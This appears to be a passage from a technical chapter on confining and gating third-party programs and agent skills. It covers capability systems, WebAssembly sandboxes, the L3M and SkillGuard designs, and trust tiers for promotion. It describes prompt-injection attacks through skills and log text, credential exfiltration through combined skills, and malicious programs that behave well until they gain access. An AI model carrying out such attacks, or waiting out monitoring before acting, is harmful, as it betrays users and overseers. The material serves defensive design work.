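Some malicious programs will pass vetting, and some honest programs have flaws that an attacker can exploit. The gate can limit the harm from both by restricting what an admitted program can reach. If the log summariser can read only the log directory, it can't steal the release credential, even if the scanners missed malicious code in it.

### The confused deputy

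Most operating systems keep a list for each file of the accounts that may read or change it, and check the list when a program tries to open the file. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this went wrong around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form computers can run) in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics in a file there, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

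The compiler had permissions from two sources, Tymshare and the user, and no way to specify which should apply to a given file. A check for the billing file's name would have protected only that file, and SYSX held other important files. Tymshare tried adding a command that let a program choose between its two sets of permissions, but some applications soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

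Hardy's solution was capabilities. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who can't write to the billing file has no capability for that file to give the compiler.

The company's agent is in much the same position as the compiler. If the agent follows an instruction in a stranger's skill to copy a file into the next release, the system checks only whether the agent has permission to do so.

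### Access lists and capabilities

A system's permissions can be laid out as a table with a row for each program and a column for each file, where each cell lists what the program may do to the file. An access list is one column, stored with the file, and a program's capabilities are one row, stored with the program. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) disputes the conclusion of many computer scientists that the two methods are equivalent. It argues that the table shows permissions at a single moment and leaves out how they change.

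Under an access list, a program supplies a file's name and the system looks up the permission separately. This let the Tymshare user supply a file's name and have the system apply the compiler's permission to it. A capability both identifies the file and gives permission to use it, so nobody can supply one without the other.

Access lists also have to name whoever gets access, and somebody has to keep those names up to date. This is manageable for employees but much harder for programs that start and stop all the time. The access-list systems that Miller and colleagues knew of therefore gave permissions to user accounts, and every program running under an account shared them. In a capability system, each running copy of a program has its own permissions, so today's run of the log summariser could be given access to only today's logs.

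Miller and colleagues argue that in nearly all real capability systems, a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has a capability to contact. If the summariser can't contact any other program, it can't share its access. Miller and colleagues make this argument in reply to the common objection that capabilities spread out of control because anyone who holds one can pass it on.

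Capabilities make confusion less likely but don't rule it out. A program that holds several capabilities and tries each until one works can make the same mistake as Tymshare's compiler. Miller and colleagues compare this approach to trying every key on a ring until one opens the door.

### The log summariser's grant

The summariser has to read logs and produce reports. Its grant could look like this:

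| Resource | What the summariser gets | How the host enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Read files in one directory | Passes a read-only handle for that directory |
| Reports | Create files in another directory | Passes a handle for an empty directory |
| Network | Nothing | Provides no function for opening a connection |
| Processor time | 60 seconds per run | Stops the program at the limit |
| Memory | 256 megabytes | Refuses requests for more |

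The summariser starts with no access and gets only what the grant lists. The grant doesn't list the source code, the release credential or the ability to start other programs, so the summariser can't use any of them.

Permission to create files, but not change or delete them, can be hard to enforce. Wasmtime runs software compiled to WebAssembly, a portable code format. Its source file for directory permissions, *filesystem.rs*, offers only read-only and read-write access, and read-write includes changing and deleting files. If the host gave the summariser read-write access to the company's report archive, the summariser could erase old reports. The host can instead give it an empty directory and move the finished reports out after each run, or supply its own function that creates a report and rejects any name already in use.

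The limits on processor time and memory stop a faulty or malicious summariser from slowing down everything else on the machine. Wasmtime lets the host set both limits.

The read permission covers every file in the log directory. If some of the logs contain passwords, the operator should move those logs elsewhere or remove the passwords before the summariser runs.

### Processes, WebAssembly and virtual machines

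An operating system runs each program in a process with its own memory. To open a file or a network connection, the process has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system. By default the kernel allows whatever the user's account allows, so running a program in its own process protects other programs' memory but not the user's files. The operator can run the summariser under a separate account with access to only two directories. On FreeBSD, Capsicum lets a process enter a mode in which it loses its account's permissions and keeps only the files and connections it already has open. The host can open the two directories, switch on this mode, and then run the summariser.

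A WebAssembly program starts with no outside access and can't call the kernel. Wasmtime's *Security* explains that the program can affect the outside world only through functions the host has linked to it. Wasmtime also keeps the program within its own memory and lets it jump only to valid points in its own code. WASI is a standard set of host functions for things like files, clocks and networking. According to WASI's *Security*, a program with no network import can't open a connection, even if the host process can. In newer versions of WASI, the compiled file lists its imports, so the gate can check which kinds of access a program might use before running it.

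These guarantees depend on Wasmtime having no serious bugs. Wasmtime's *What is considered a security vulnerability?* includes any file access outside the granted directories. The developers have added backup protections, such as placing two gigabytes of memory that no program should touch in front of each program's own. Wasmtime has only basic defences against Spectre, a family of attacks that expose secret data by exploiting how a processor guesses which instructions come next.

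A virtual machine gives the program a whole simulated computer with its own operating system. The software that runs it, the hypervisor, controls how much memory and which disks and network cards the simulated computer has. It doesn't usually control access to individual files, so the operator would copy the logs onto a separate disk, attach that disk read-only, and leave out the network card. A program that takes over the operating system inside the virtual machine still has to break out of the hypervisor. The textbook chapter *Access Control* points out that virtualization moves the problem to protecting the virtualization layer.

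An operator can combine all three. If the summariser runs in Wasmtime, inside a restricted process, inside a virtual machine, it would have to exploit a flaw in each to reach the rest of the company's network.

### L3M's tokens

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent harness from Amazon that uses capabilities throughout. The harness is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Its agents extend it by writing their own Lean programs, and it can load bundles of programs as plugins. The design assumes that text planted by an attacker completely controls the model's next tool calls. Even then, the model should be able to do only what its grant allows.

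When an agent starts, L3M creates a token for each kind of access in the agent's grant. Each token contains its own limits. The file token, for instance, lists the directories the agent may use, and the network token lists the hosts it may contact. Every function that affects the outside world takes a token as an argument. The function for fetching a web page takes a network token and a web address, and refuses the request if the address isn't on one of the token's hosts. L3M checks again just before it contacts the operating system. It also offers the model only the tools that the agent's tokens cover.

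A program can't make its own token, because each token type has a private constructor that only the module defining the type can use. In every build, a checker rejects code that creates a token outside that module, and code that writes files or starts processes outside a short list of trusted modules. The checker examines the code after Lean has resolved all the names, so renaming a forbidden function doesn't hide it.

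### A program's type as its permission request

In L3M, a program's type specifies its inputs and outputs, as in most programming languages, but also limits its access to the outside world. Each program has a footprint, a list of the kinds of access it uses, such as reading files. Lean makes the functions for a kind of access available only if the footprint includes it. If a log summariser's footprint lists only file reading but its code contains a web request, Lean rejects the program.

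This makes the footprint much more reliable than the permission fields in ordinary skills. An operator can learn what kinds of access the program could use by reading the footprint instead of the code.

L3M makes three checks before it admits a program:

1. **The form of the code.** The file must be a single expression that avoids certain features of Lean. L3M checks this before Lean interprets the file, because interpreting Lean source can itself run code. Afterwards it checks the definitions the program relies on, and rejects the program if any of them is unsafe, adds a new axiom, or creates a token outside the proper module.
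2. **The type.** The program must have the type that L3M reserves for tools. This type offers eleven kinds of access, and the program can use only those in its footprint.
3. **The agent's access.** L3M must allow programs to use everything in the footprint, and the agent must hold tokens that cover it. Otherwise L3M doesn't offer the program to the model.

If one program in a plugin fails, L3M rejects the whole plugin. An admitted program can't call the model directly or run a shell. It can start other agents, but it can't grant them more access than the agent it works for has. L3M may review some of the program's calls, depending on whether their effects can be undone.

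The footprint lists the kinds of access a program uses, but the program's tokens come from the agent and carry the agent's limits. If the log summariser's footprint includes file reading, the summariser could therefore read every directory that the agent can, including the source code. To restrict it to the logs, the operator could run it under a second agent whose grant covers only the log directory.

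### What Eisenach and colleagues proved

Eisenach and colleagues proved theorems about individual checks in the code that L3M runs, but together these theorems don't prove that the whole system is safe.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| L3M creates a token only for access that the grant includes | Proved |
| No program can forge a token | Enforced by the build checker, but not proved |
| A file path can't lead out of the permitted directories | Proved for the text of the path; a separate check at run time handles links |
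| An accepted program contains none of the forbidden forms | Proved |
| An accepted program directly names only approved definitions | Proved |
| An accepted plugin has a permitted name and footprint | Proved |
| Together, the checks confine a malicious program | Argued from the design and tested, but not proved |

The last row matters most for a stranger's program. Nothing proves that malicious Lean source can't affect the host while L3M loads it. A cautious operator could load such a program inside a virtual machine first.

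The theorems also depend on a trusted base that includes Lean, the Linux kernel, six small files of C code, several ordinary programs such as Git, and the person who writes the first grant. If that person gives one agent both the company's source code and unrestricted network access, L3M will allow it.

### SkillGuard's permissions for written skills

L3M's checks on programs work only for code in Lean, but most skills are largely English instructions, which the agent follows using its own tools. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) controls these skills by checking the agent's tool calls before they run.

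In SkillGuard, each skill has a manifest modelled on those in Android apps. The manifest lists permissions, such as reading files or posting data to the web, and states whether SkillGuard should allow each action, ask the user, or deny it. An entry can also set conditions, such as limiting the skill to files in the current workspace. When the agent calls a tool, SkillGuard determines which permission the call needs and blocks the call unless a permission in force covers it.

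Shell commands take more work to check, because one command can run a script that does almost anything. SkillGuard has a second AI agent read the command and any scripts it runs, then list the permissions they need. If this analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command.

In one test, an attacker added a "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents. The step ran a script that sent the document to the attacker's server. The skill's manifest allowed it to read files but not to post data to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script.

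To check whether their list of permissions was broad enough, Pan and colleagues read 1,260 real skills. They found 1,408 mentions of things a skill would act on, such as files or web pages, and the list covered all but one. They then tested SkillGuard on 50 skills with three agents. Each skill had two versions, one where the malicious instruction blended in with the rest and one where it was obvious.

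| Agent | Blended attacks that succeeded, of 50 | Obvious attacks that succeeded, of 50 | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, without SkillGuard | 39 | 28 | 39 of 42 |
| Gemini CLI, with SkillGuard | 27 | 18 | 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI, without SkillGuard | 12 | 24 | 40 of 41 |
| Codex CLI, with SkillGuard | 3 | 7 | 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code, without SkillGuard | 2 | 3 | 29 of 41 |
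| Claude Code, with SkillGuard | 1 | 2 | 29 of 41 |

With SkillGuard, the attack success rate across the three agents fell from 35.3% to 20.7% for blended attacks and from 36.7% to 18.0% for obvious ones. The share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 87.1% to 80.6%, and the whole loss came from Codex CLI.

Many of the remaining attacks used permissions that the skill already had. One was an instruction for an email skill to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address. The skill needed permission to send email, so SkillGuard had no basis for blocking the attack. Another was an instruction for the Word skill to replace politically sensitive words, which takes the same permissions as any other edit. Limiting a skill to certain web addresses would stop some attacks like the first, but any permission to edit documents allows bad edits as well as good ones.

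SkillGuard might do better in ordinary use, because the tests automatically approved every request for a declared permission and a real user might refuse some. But it might also do worse, because an attacker who publishes a skill can also write its manifest and declare network access. In the tests, two of the researchers wrote the manifests from the harmless versions of the skills, so an attack that needed an extra permission stood out.

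### What skills declare and what they can reach

Pandey and colleagues compared what skills declare with what their files suggest they can do. The standard skill format has only one field for declaring access, "allowed-tools", and only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header used it. Of those 770, 22% had declarations that matched, 59% left out something the skill could do, and 39% listed something it didn't appear to need (some did both).

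Researchers studying phone apps and browser extensions have usually found the opposite problem, that developers ask for too much access. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. A phone app can't use a permission it didn't request, but a skill can use any tool the agent has, so its author loses nothing by leaving a tool undeclared. Skill authors most often left out shell commands and network access. They couldn't have declared access to credentials, because the field has no term for it.

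Authors on ClawHub filled in the declaration field nearly twice as often as authors on the other marketplace, skillsmp, but 88% of the ClawHub declarations were incomplete, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

Most skills that could affect a lot appear benign. The study rated 1,621 skills as having high or critical exposure, based on how much they could affect, and judged 1,306 of these benign. To check for missed attacks, the team read 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full and found none.

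A language model inferred what each skill could do, so individual results may be wrong. Metano Labs, which employs three of the five researchers, built the scanner, and no outside group has evaluated it. Trial runs give the results some support, though. Of 91 skills that had filled in the field and were seen using a comparable kind of access, 54 used a kind they hadn't declared.

The gate therefore can't just grant a program the access listed in its declaration. Someone has to work out what access the task needs, as with the log summariser.

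### Harmless programs that are dangerous together

Two programs can together leak credentials that neither could leak alone. For example, one program may be able to read credentials but have no network access, while another can post messages but can't read credentials. If the first can pass data to the second, the credentials can get out.

Pandey and colleagues found 397 skills, about 6% of their sample, that could both read credentials and use the network. They found 628 with what security researchers call the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. They suggest that marketplaces review skills with these combinations by hand. At ten minutes each, one person could review all 628 in about three weeks.

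But refusing every skill with a dangerous combination doesn't prevent the combination from arising between skills. Suppose a gate refuses the 397 skills and installs $n$ of the others at random. Let $a$ be the share of the remaining skills that can read credentials, and $b$ the share that can use the network. No remaining skill can do both, so the chance that the system ends up with at least one of each is

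$$1 - (1-a)^n - (1-b)^n + (1-a-b)^n$$

In the study's sample, $a$ is about 0.07 and $b$ is about 0.26. The chance is therefore about 49% with ten skills installed and about 77% with twenty.

The combination is harmful only if data can pass from one program to the other. In an ordinary agent it usually can, since the model reads one program's output and writes the next program's input. SkillGuard has a related weakness. It checks each tool call against one list of permissions for the whole session, and every loaded skill adds to that list, so one skill's network permission may allow a request that another skill prompted.

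To find these routes, a gate can list everything that can read the private data, then keep adding whatever can read the output of programs on the list until it stops growing. If anything on the list can use the network, the data could leak. The log summariser has no network access, but the agent reads its reports and publishes releases. A malicious summariser could hide customers' addresses in a report, which the agent might then publish.

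L3M restricts network access for jobs that run as a series of steps in containers (isolated environments for running software). Once a step has access to private source code, neither that step nor any later one can use the network. Eisenach and colleagues proved that L3M's plans follow this rule, but they assume that the container software carries out the plan correctly.

### Limiting what a message can leak

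Sometimes a task needs both private data and the network. Eisenach and colleagues give the example of an agent that works on secret source code and needs to know about recent research. They divide the work between two agents. The private agent can read the code but has no network access, so it sends a request such as "Find recent advances in adaptive gradient methods" to the researcher agent. The researcher searches the web and sends back a summary, without being able to read the code.

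This puts a limit on how much of the source can leak. Let $S$ be the source, $M$ everything that the private agent sends, $R$ everything that the researcher sends out, and $P$ the information that is already public. If $M$ always has a fixed length of $k$ bytes, then

$$I(S;R \mid P) \le I(S;M \mid P) \le H(M \mid P) \le 8k \text{ bits}$$

The first quantity is how much the researcher's traffic reveals about the source to someone who already has the public information. The researcher learns about the source only from $M$, and searching or rewriting can't add to that information. The traffic therefore can't reveal more about the source than $H$, the total information content of $M$, which is at most $8k$ bits if $M$ is $k$ bytes long.

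The question above is 49 characters long. Padded to 64 bytes, it could leak at most 512 bits, even if the researcher then sent out gigabytes. That is a tiny fraction of a large program's source code, but it is enough for two 256-bit encryption keys, so the private agent shouldn't have access to keys.

The bound holds only under certain conditions:

- **The length must be fixed.** Otherwise the private agent could send 40 characters to mean "yes" and 41 to mean "no", whatever the characters were.
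- **$M$ must include every message.** Ten 64-byte messages can leak up to 5,120 bits.
- **There must be no other route between the agents.** Shared files are an obvious one, but timing also counts. If the private agent can choose any second in a minute to send its message, the choice could carry almost six more bits.

L3M's grants separate the two agents, but they don't guarantee these conditions, and L3M doesn't yet enforce a limit on the number of bits.

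Eisenach and colleagues have designed, but not implemented, an extension that would record how many bytes of each kind of private data an agent had read and how many bytes it had sent since. The agent could have leaked no more of that data than the smaller of the two totals. For example, an agent that had read 64 bytes of payroll data and then sent two 50-byte requests could have leaked at most 64 bytes of it.

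### Output that steers the model

A program can also do harm through its output. In some terminals, printed text can contain control sequences that run commands or change files. Wasmtime therefore replaces these sequences with harmless text when a program's output goes to a terminal.

A model that reads a program's output has a similar weakness, but a harmful instruction to a model can be ordinary English, which is much harder to filter. L3M marks tool output as untrusted before the model reads it. Eisenach and colleagues say this reduces the risk but don't count it as a security boundary.

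Even a log summariser with no malicious code can pass on an attack. Web server logs record text that visitors choose, such as the addresses they request. If a visitor puts an instruction in an address and the summariser quotes it, the agent will read it and may follow it using its own access, which is much wider than the summariser's.

Eisenach and colleagues propose having another model read the untrusted text. In their example, an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write. It calls a program that fetches a report and starts a second agent, which has no access to the network or the first agent's files. The program asks the second agent one question, such as whether the report describes a new fault in a certain component. It returns only "yes", "no" or "unclear" to the first agent, and turns any other reply into "unclear".

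An attacker who takes control of the second agent can affect only which of the three words it returns. Each call therefore carries at most

$$\log_2 3 \approx 1.6 \text{ bits}$$

from the report to the first agent. This assumes that the call's timing and any failures reveal nothing more. Over 100 calls the limit is about 158 bits. The protection also disappears if the first agent reads the report itself.

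The bound limits the attacker's influence, but the answer can still be wrong. An attacker who controls a single bit can return a false "no" about a real fault, and the agent may then leave the fault unfixed.

A log summariser needs to return more than one word, but its output can still be limited to a fixed set of answers. It could return counts for ten types of error, each between 0 and 999, which allows up to about 100 bits ($10 \times \log_2 1000 \approx 99.7$). A malicious summariser could report false counts, but it couldn't include a sentence telling the agent what to do. The agent would lose details that a written summary could give, such as which customer saw an error and what happened just before it.

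## How a program earns more access

A small grant limits both the harm the log summariser can do and its usefulness. After a few weeks, the company may want it to read a second service's logs, or to write free text instead of counts. The gate then needs a rule for deciding whether the summariser's record justifies a wider grant.

### Proposed tiers

Jiang and colleagues propose four tiers of access for skills. In the first, the agent sees only the skill's name and description. In the second, it can read the instructions. In the third, the skill can act, but a person approves each action or a sandbox restricts it. In the fourth, it acts without approval, within set permissions and under monitoring. A skill that works reliably in the third tier "over multiple invocations" may move up to the fourth, and a single safety violation should move it down. Jiang and colleagues don't specify how many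 invocations are enough.

The second tier protects the system only if the harness blocks tool use while a skill is at that tier, because an agent that reads the skill's instructions may start following them with its own tools. The harness also has to control promotion, because a skill's description could otherwise lead the agent to load the skill at a higher tier.

Xu and Yan (2026), in *Agent Skills for Large Language Models*, tie each tier to the vetting that a skill has passed:

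| Tier | Required checks | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Unvetted | Static analysis | Instructions only, no tools |
| Community-reviewed | Static analysis, language-model review, community audit | Read-only tools, with the user's confirmation |
| Organisation-vetted | Static analysis, language-model review, sandbox run, administrator's approval | Declared tools and some files, no network |
| Vendor-certified | Static analysis, language-model review, sandbox run, comparison of declared and observed permissions, vendor's review | All tools, code execution and network |

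A skill with a clean history can move up a tier, while one that makes unexpected tool calls or probes the limits of its permissions moves down or loses its access. Xu and Yan don't explain how a clean history combines with the required checks, so it is unclear whether a stranger's skill could ever reach the top tier by behaving well. The top tier also conflicts with least privilege, because it would give a vendor-certified log summariser network access it doesn't need. A gate can avoid this by making each promotion add one specific permission, such as reading one more directory.

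*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a "trust gradient" for agents that do office work. At "shadow", the agent drafts actions that never run. At "assist", a person approves each draft. At "autonomous-sampled", the agent acts and a person checks a sample afterwards. At "full", the agent acts freely, subject to later audit. Each skill has its own level, so a sales agent could assess new customers without supervision while only drafting contracts. Some actions, such as legal commitments and large refunds, always need approval.

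In this design, only a person can raise a skill's level. A simple program with fixed rules, not a language model, can lower it after a serious decline in performance. Larsen and Moghaddam leave open how a skill's results should otherwise affect its level.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) bases a skill's access on how thoroughly it has been verified, not on its track record. The four levels are "unverified", "declared", "tested" and "formal", and a skill's level can't rise while the agent is running. When the agent uses an unverified skill, a person has to approve every irreversible action, such as sending an email. At "declared", a trusted reviewer has examined the skill, and the harness no longer requires approval for actions on the skill's declared list. "Tested" also requires the skill to pass adversarial tests, and "formal" requires a machine-checked proof, which Metere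 considers out of reach for now. He prefers fixed levels to a continuous score because an agent might gradually argue its way to a higher score.

### Evidence about access the program doesn't have yet

A clean record at one tier may reveal little about how a program will behave at the next. If the summariser has no function for opening a network connection, it can run for years without showing how it would use one. Xu and Yan's lowest tier has the same problem, since a skill without tools can't build a record of using them well.

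In shadow mode, the harness lets the summariser request files from the second service's logs, records the requests, and refuses them all. If the summariser also requests the customer database, the company finds out before any data is at risk. But a program can often detect that its requests are failing, and a malicious one could request only reasonable files until it starts receiving them.

Checking a sample of real actions avoids that problem but misses rare harm. If a person checks 5% of the summariser's actions at random, a single harmful action has a 95% chance of going unchecked. Even with twenty harmful actions, there is a 36% chance that none is checked.

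A promotion should also specify exactly what it permits. Xu and Yan describe research by Schmotz and colleagues in which a user of a popular coding agent approved a harmless action and chose "Don't ask again". The approval then covered closely related harmful actions.

### Counting only verified successes

Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by Doing*, describe a service from the company Zep that writes skills from records of agents' past work. Its rules for evidence would also suit a gate for outside programs. Each version of a skill has one of three maturity levels:

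- **Provisional:** one past task supports the skill.
- **Corroborated:** two or more tasks support it. A failed attempt and its retries count as a single task.
- **Established:** the skill's trust value has reached a threshold that the operator sets.

The trust value depends on trials, which are uses of the skill that end in a verified success or failure. The verdict must come from a registered tool, an authorised person, or an outside system such as a test suite. An agent's own report of success doesn't count. Without this rule, a malicious summariser could raise its own trust value by reporting to the agent that every run succeeded.

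The trust value is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate, calculated with a method called the Wilson score. When all $n$ trials succeed, it simplifies to

$$T = \frac{n}{n + 1.96^2} \approx \frac{n}{n + 3.84}$$

Five successes out of five give a trust value of only 0.57. A skill needs 35 straight successes to reach 0.9 and 381 to reach 0.99. One failure in 100 trials lowers the value from 0.963 to 0.946.

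The service uses a different score to rank skills in search results:

$$w = \frac{k \cdot \frac{a}{a+1} + s}{k + t}$$

Here $a$ is the number of past tasks that support the skill, $s$ is the number of successes in $t$ trials, and $k$ sets the weight of the starting estimate. With $k = 4$ and one supporting task, a skill starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.8 after six successes, when its trust value is 0.61. The higher score gives a new skill a chance to be useful, while the lower trust value limits how quickly it can count as established. A gate could likewise let the agent try the new summariser often before giving the summariser more access.

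Zep has built these levels into a working service, but Chalef and colleagues' experiments measured whether the skills helped and didn't test the levels. Skills written from a stronger model's work raised the success rates of three weaker models by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points on the same tasks. The levels don't control access, because Zep doesn't run the skills. A verified success, like a passed unit test, shows only that the task was done.

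| Design | What raises a program's level | What lowers it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Reliable supervised use | One safety violation | Proposed |
| Xu and Yan | Further checks, clean history | Unexpected behaviour | Proposed |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | A person's decision | A serious decline in performance | Proposed |
| Metere | New verification between sessions | Any edit, until someone verifies the new version | Based on working software; evaluation only outlined |
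| Chalef and colleagues | Verified successes | Verified failures | In use, but the levels are untested |

Most systems would need better records before they could use any rule based on experience. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agent Skills*, checked eight systems against a list of things a harness should do with skills. They gave 15 ratings of "partial" or "not established", 14 of which concerned recording what skills did and learning from the records. A list of installed skills doesn't show which ones the agent used for a task, and a record that the agent loaded a skill doesn't show that it followed the skill's instructions.

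Popularity is a poor substitute for such records. Jiang and colleagues report that one skill in the ClawHavoc period reached the top of ClawHub's rankings with the help of 4,000 faked downloads.

### AERA: new code starts with little influence

Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, took a different approach in a system called AERA, which learns by writing many small programs that predict events. AERA gives each of these programs a reliability score:

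$$R = \frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{all predictions} + 1}$$

A program with no record scores 0. One correct prediction raises the score to 0.5, and nine correct out of nine raise it to 0.9. When a prediction depends on several programs in a chain, AERA multiplies their scores, so three programs that each score 0.5 give it a likelihood of 0.125. AERA uses these likelihoods to decide what to work on first, so other things being equal, it works on results from code with a good record before results from new code.

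A new program can start with some evidence if it fits past events. In one example, AERA has seen two yellow number 19 buses go to the university. It writes a rule that covers both, and the rule starts with a score of 2/3. A company could give the log summariser a similar start by running it on old logs whose errors are known.

If a program's score drops below a threshold, AERA keeps checking its predictions but stops passing them to the rest of the system. The program returns to normal use if its score recovers. If the score drops below a second, lower threshold, AERA deletes the program.

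A long record of correct predictions can hide a recent change in a program. If the first threshold is 0.9, a program with 19 correct predictions out of 19 goes on probation after two straight failures. A program with 999 out of 999 goes on probation only after 111, even though the first few may already be signs of a serious problem. AERA therefore makes the decision with a temporary score based on a fixed number of predictions.

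Nivel and colleagues built AERA, which learned to take part in interviews by watching two people hold them. All of its code came from its designers or from its own learning, so the experiments didn't involve hostile programs. The score also measures only accuracy, so a malicious program that predicted well would gain influence as quickly as an honest one.

### Agoric systems: programs pay their way

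In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed that programs pay for the processor time and storage they use, and charge other programs for their services. They called such systems "agoric", after the Greek word for a marketplace. The log summariser might charge the agent for each report. If the agent found the reports worth buying, the summariser could afford more processor time; otherwise it would run out of money.

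In a companion paper, *Incentive Engineering*, programs bid for short slices of processor time. Their bids rise automatically while they wait, so a program with enough money eventually gets a turn. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If the top two bids are 8 and 5, the winner pays 5. This way, a program gains nothing by guessing the other bids and can bid what the time is worth to it. Programs also pay rent for storage, and the system evicts any program that can't pay.

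A newcomer has no record to show potential customers, but it can post a cash bond that it loses if it performs badly. Both sides then have to trust someone to hold the money and judge the work. Miller and Drexler also suggest that rating services pose as ordinary customers. If a supplier can't tell which customers are inspectors, it has a reason to treat all of them well.

A program's earnings are a reasonable guide to how much processor time it should get, but a poor guide to what data it should see. The summariser might earn a lot from good reports and still have no need for the release credential. In a market open to outside money, an attacker could also fund a malicious program. Miller and Drexler's agoric systems were a proposal, and their paper included a section on why nobody had yet built one.

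### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose each run of the log summariser has the same chance $p$ of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ runs without harm is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

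| Upper bound on the harm rate | Clean runs needed | Time at one run an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 12 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3.4 years |

The right bound depends on what a harmful run could do. At one run an hour, a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 means about one harmful run every six weeks. This might be acceptable if the worst result is a misleading table, but not if the summariser could publish a release.

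Some bad programs will also pass. A program that causes harm in 1 in 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 clean runs. If strangers offered 100 such programs, about five would earn promotion.

The bound also depends on how reliably the gate detects harm. If it detects each harmful run with probability $q$, the bound becomes about $3/(qn)$. A gate that misses half of all harmful runs needs about 6,000 runs with no detected harm to reach a bound of 1 in 1,000.

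The runs also have to resemble the program's future work. Running the summariser 3,000 times on the same file provides little more evidence than running it once. A record built on one service's logs may not apply to another's, which could use a different format or contain passwords.

### Programs that wait

The rule of three only works if a program's chance of causing harm stays the same, so it fails for a program that waits. A malicious summariser could behave perfectly for its first 3,000 runs and steal data on the next, or it could wait for a certain date or until it can reach a release credential. Its chance of causing harm would then be zero during the trial and close to one afterwards.

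A clean record can't distinguish an honest program from a malicious one that is waiting to misbehave, because both would produce the same record. In the earlier vetting example, about 1 in 940 admitted programs was malicious. If all the malicious programs wait, that share is the same after 3,000 clean runs. If half of them wait and the others quickly reveal themselves, the share falls to about 1 in 1,900, and more clean runs won't reduce it further.

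Publishing the promotion rule lets an attacker know how long to behave well before attacking. The gate could promote programs at random times instead, but this doesn't help against a program that attacks only once it has the credential. Clean runs are good evidence about accidental faults, which aren't timed to follow a promotion. Against deliberate attacks, the gate has to rely more on limiting the access it grants and on giving suppliers a reason to stay honest.

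### When honesty pays

Suppose honest access is worth $v$ a month to the summariser's supplier, perhaps in fees. The supplier values each month's income at a fraction $d$ of the same income a month earlier. If the supplier stays honest, its future access is worth

$$dv + d^2v + d^3v + \dots = \frac{dv}{1-d}$$

Now suppose the supplier could gain $G$ by abusing the access once. The gate catches the abuse with probability $q$ and then permanently withdraws the access. The supplier's expected loss is $q$ times the value of its future access, so the abuse doesn't pay if

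$$G \le \frac{q\,d\,v}{1-d}$$

With $q = 0.5$, $d = 0.9$ and $v = 10$, the limit on $G$ is 45. The condition also applies to a supplier that plans to abuse its access every month until the gate catches it. When $G$ is exactly 45, that plan and staying honest permanently are each worth 100, counting the current month.

| Detection chance $q$ | Discount factor $d$ | Monthly value $v$ | Largest gain deterred |
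|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 10 | 495 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The supplier's reason to behave depends heavily on the discount factor, which falls if the supplier expects the company to replace the summariser soon. If the company announces that it will drop a program next month, the supplier loses most of its reason to behave.

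Promotion changes both sides of the condition. Access to a second service's logs might raise the summariser's monthly value to its supplier from 10 to 12, which raises the limit to 54. But if a thief could sell those logs for 200, the promotion would make abuse worthwhile. The gate should therefore check the program's record and also compare the harm a new permission makes possible with what the supplier would lose.

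A supplier who only wants to abuse its access gets no value from using it honestly, so $v = 0$ and the limit is zero. Increasing the chance of detection doesn't change this, because the supplier has nothing to lose. The same is true of someone who steals an honest supplier's account. In both cases, the company can protect itself only by keeping the grant small, which limits what there is to gain.

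A bond can give such a supplier something to lose. If the supplier forfeits a bond $B$ when the gate catches it, the condition becomes

$$G \le q\left(B + \frac{dv}{1-d}\right)$$

With $v = 0$, $q = 0.5$ and $B = 100$, the bond deters any abuse worth up to 50. But it would also turn away many people who share useful programs for free.

All of these numbers are hard to know. The company can estimate what its credential would be worth to a thief, but can only guess what honest access is worth to an anonymous author.

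### Tying trust to exact bytes

A record of good behaviour applies only to the version of the code that produced it. If the summariser's author changes one line after 3,000 clean runs, the new version has had no runs. The attackers behind the credential-stealing skills that TechRadar reported on in August 2026 took advantage of this by publishing a harmless version first and adding the harmful code later.

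The gate can prevent such a switch by storing the program's hash with its grant and checking it before each run. If a single byte changes, the hash no longer matches and the grant doesn't apply. In Metere's design, a signature covers both the skill's content and its manifest, so nobody can add a permission undetected either. A person must approve any edit the agent makes to a skill, and the edited skill must be verified again before the next session. The harness also rejects an older signed version once it has encountered a newer one, so an attacker can't bring back an old version with a known flaw.

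Jiang and colleagues recommend version pinning, where a system keeps using one specific version instead of automatically taking the latest. This stops a malicious update from spreading, but it also delays security fixes. The gate can reduce the delay by vetting the new version while the old one keeps running, then comparing their results on the same logs.

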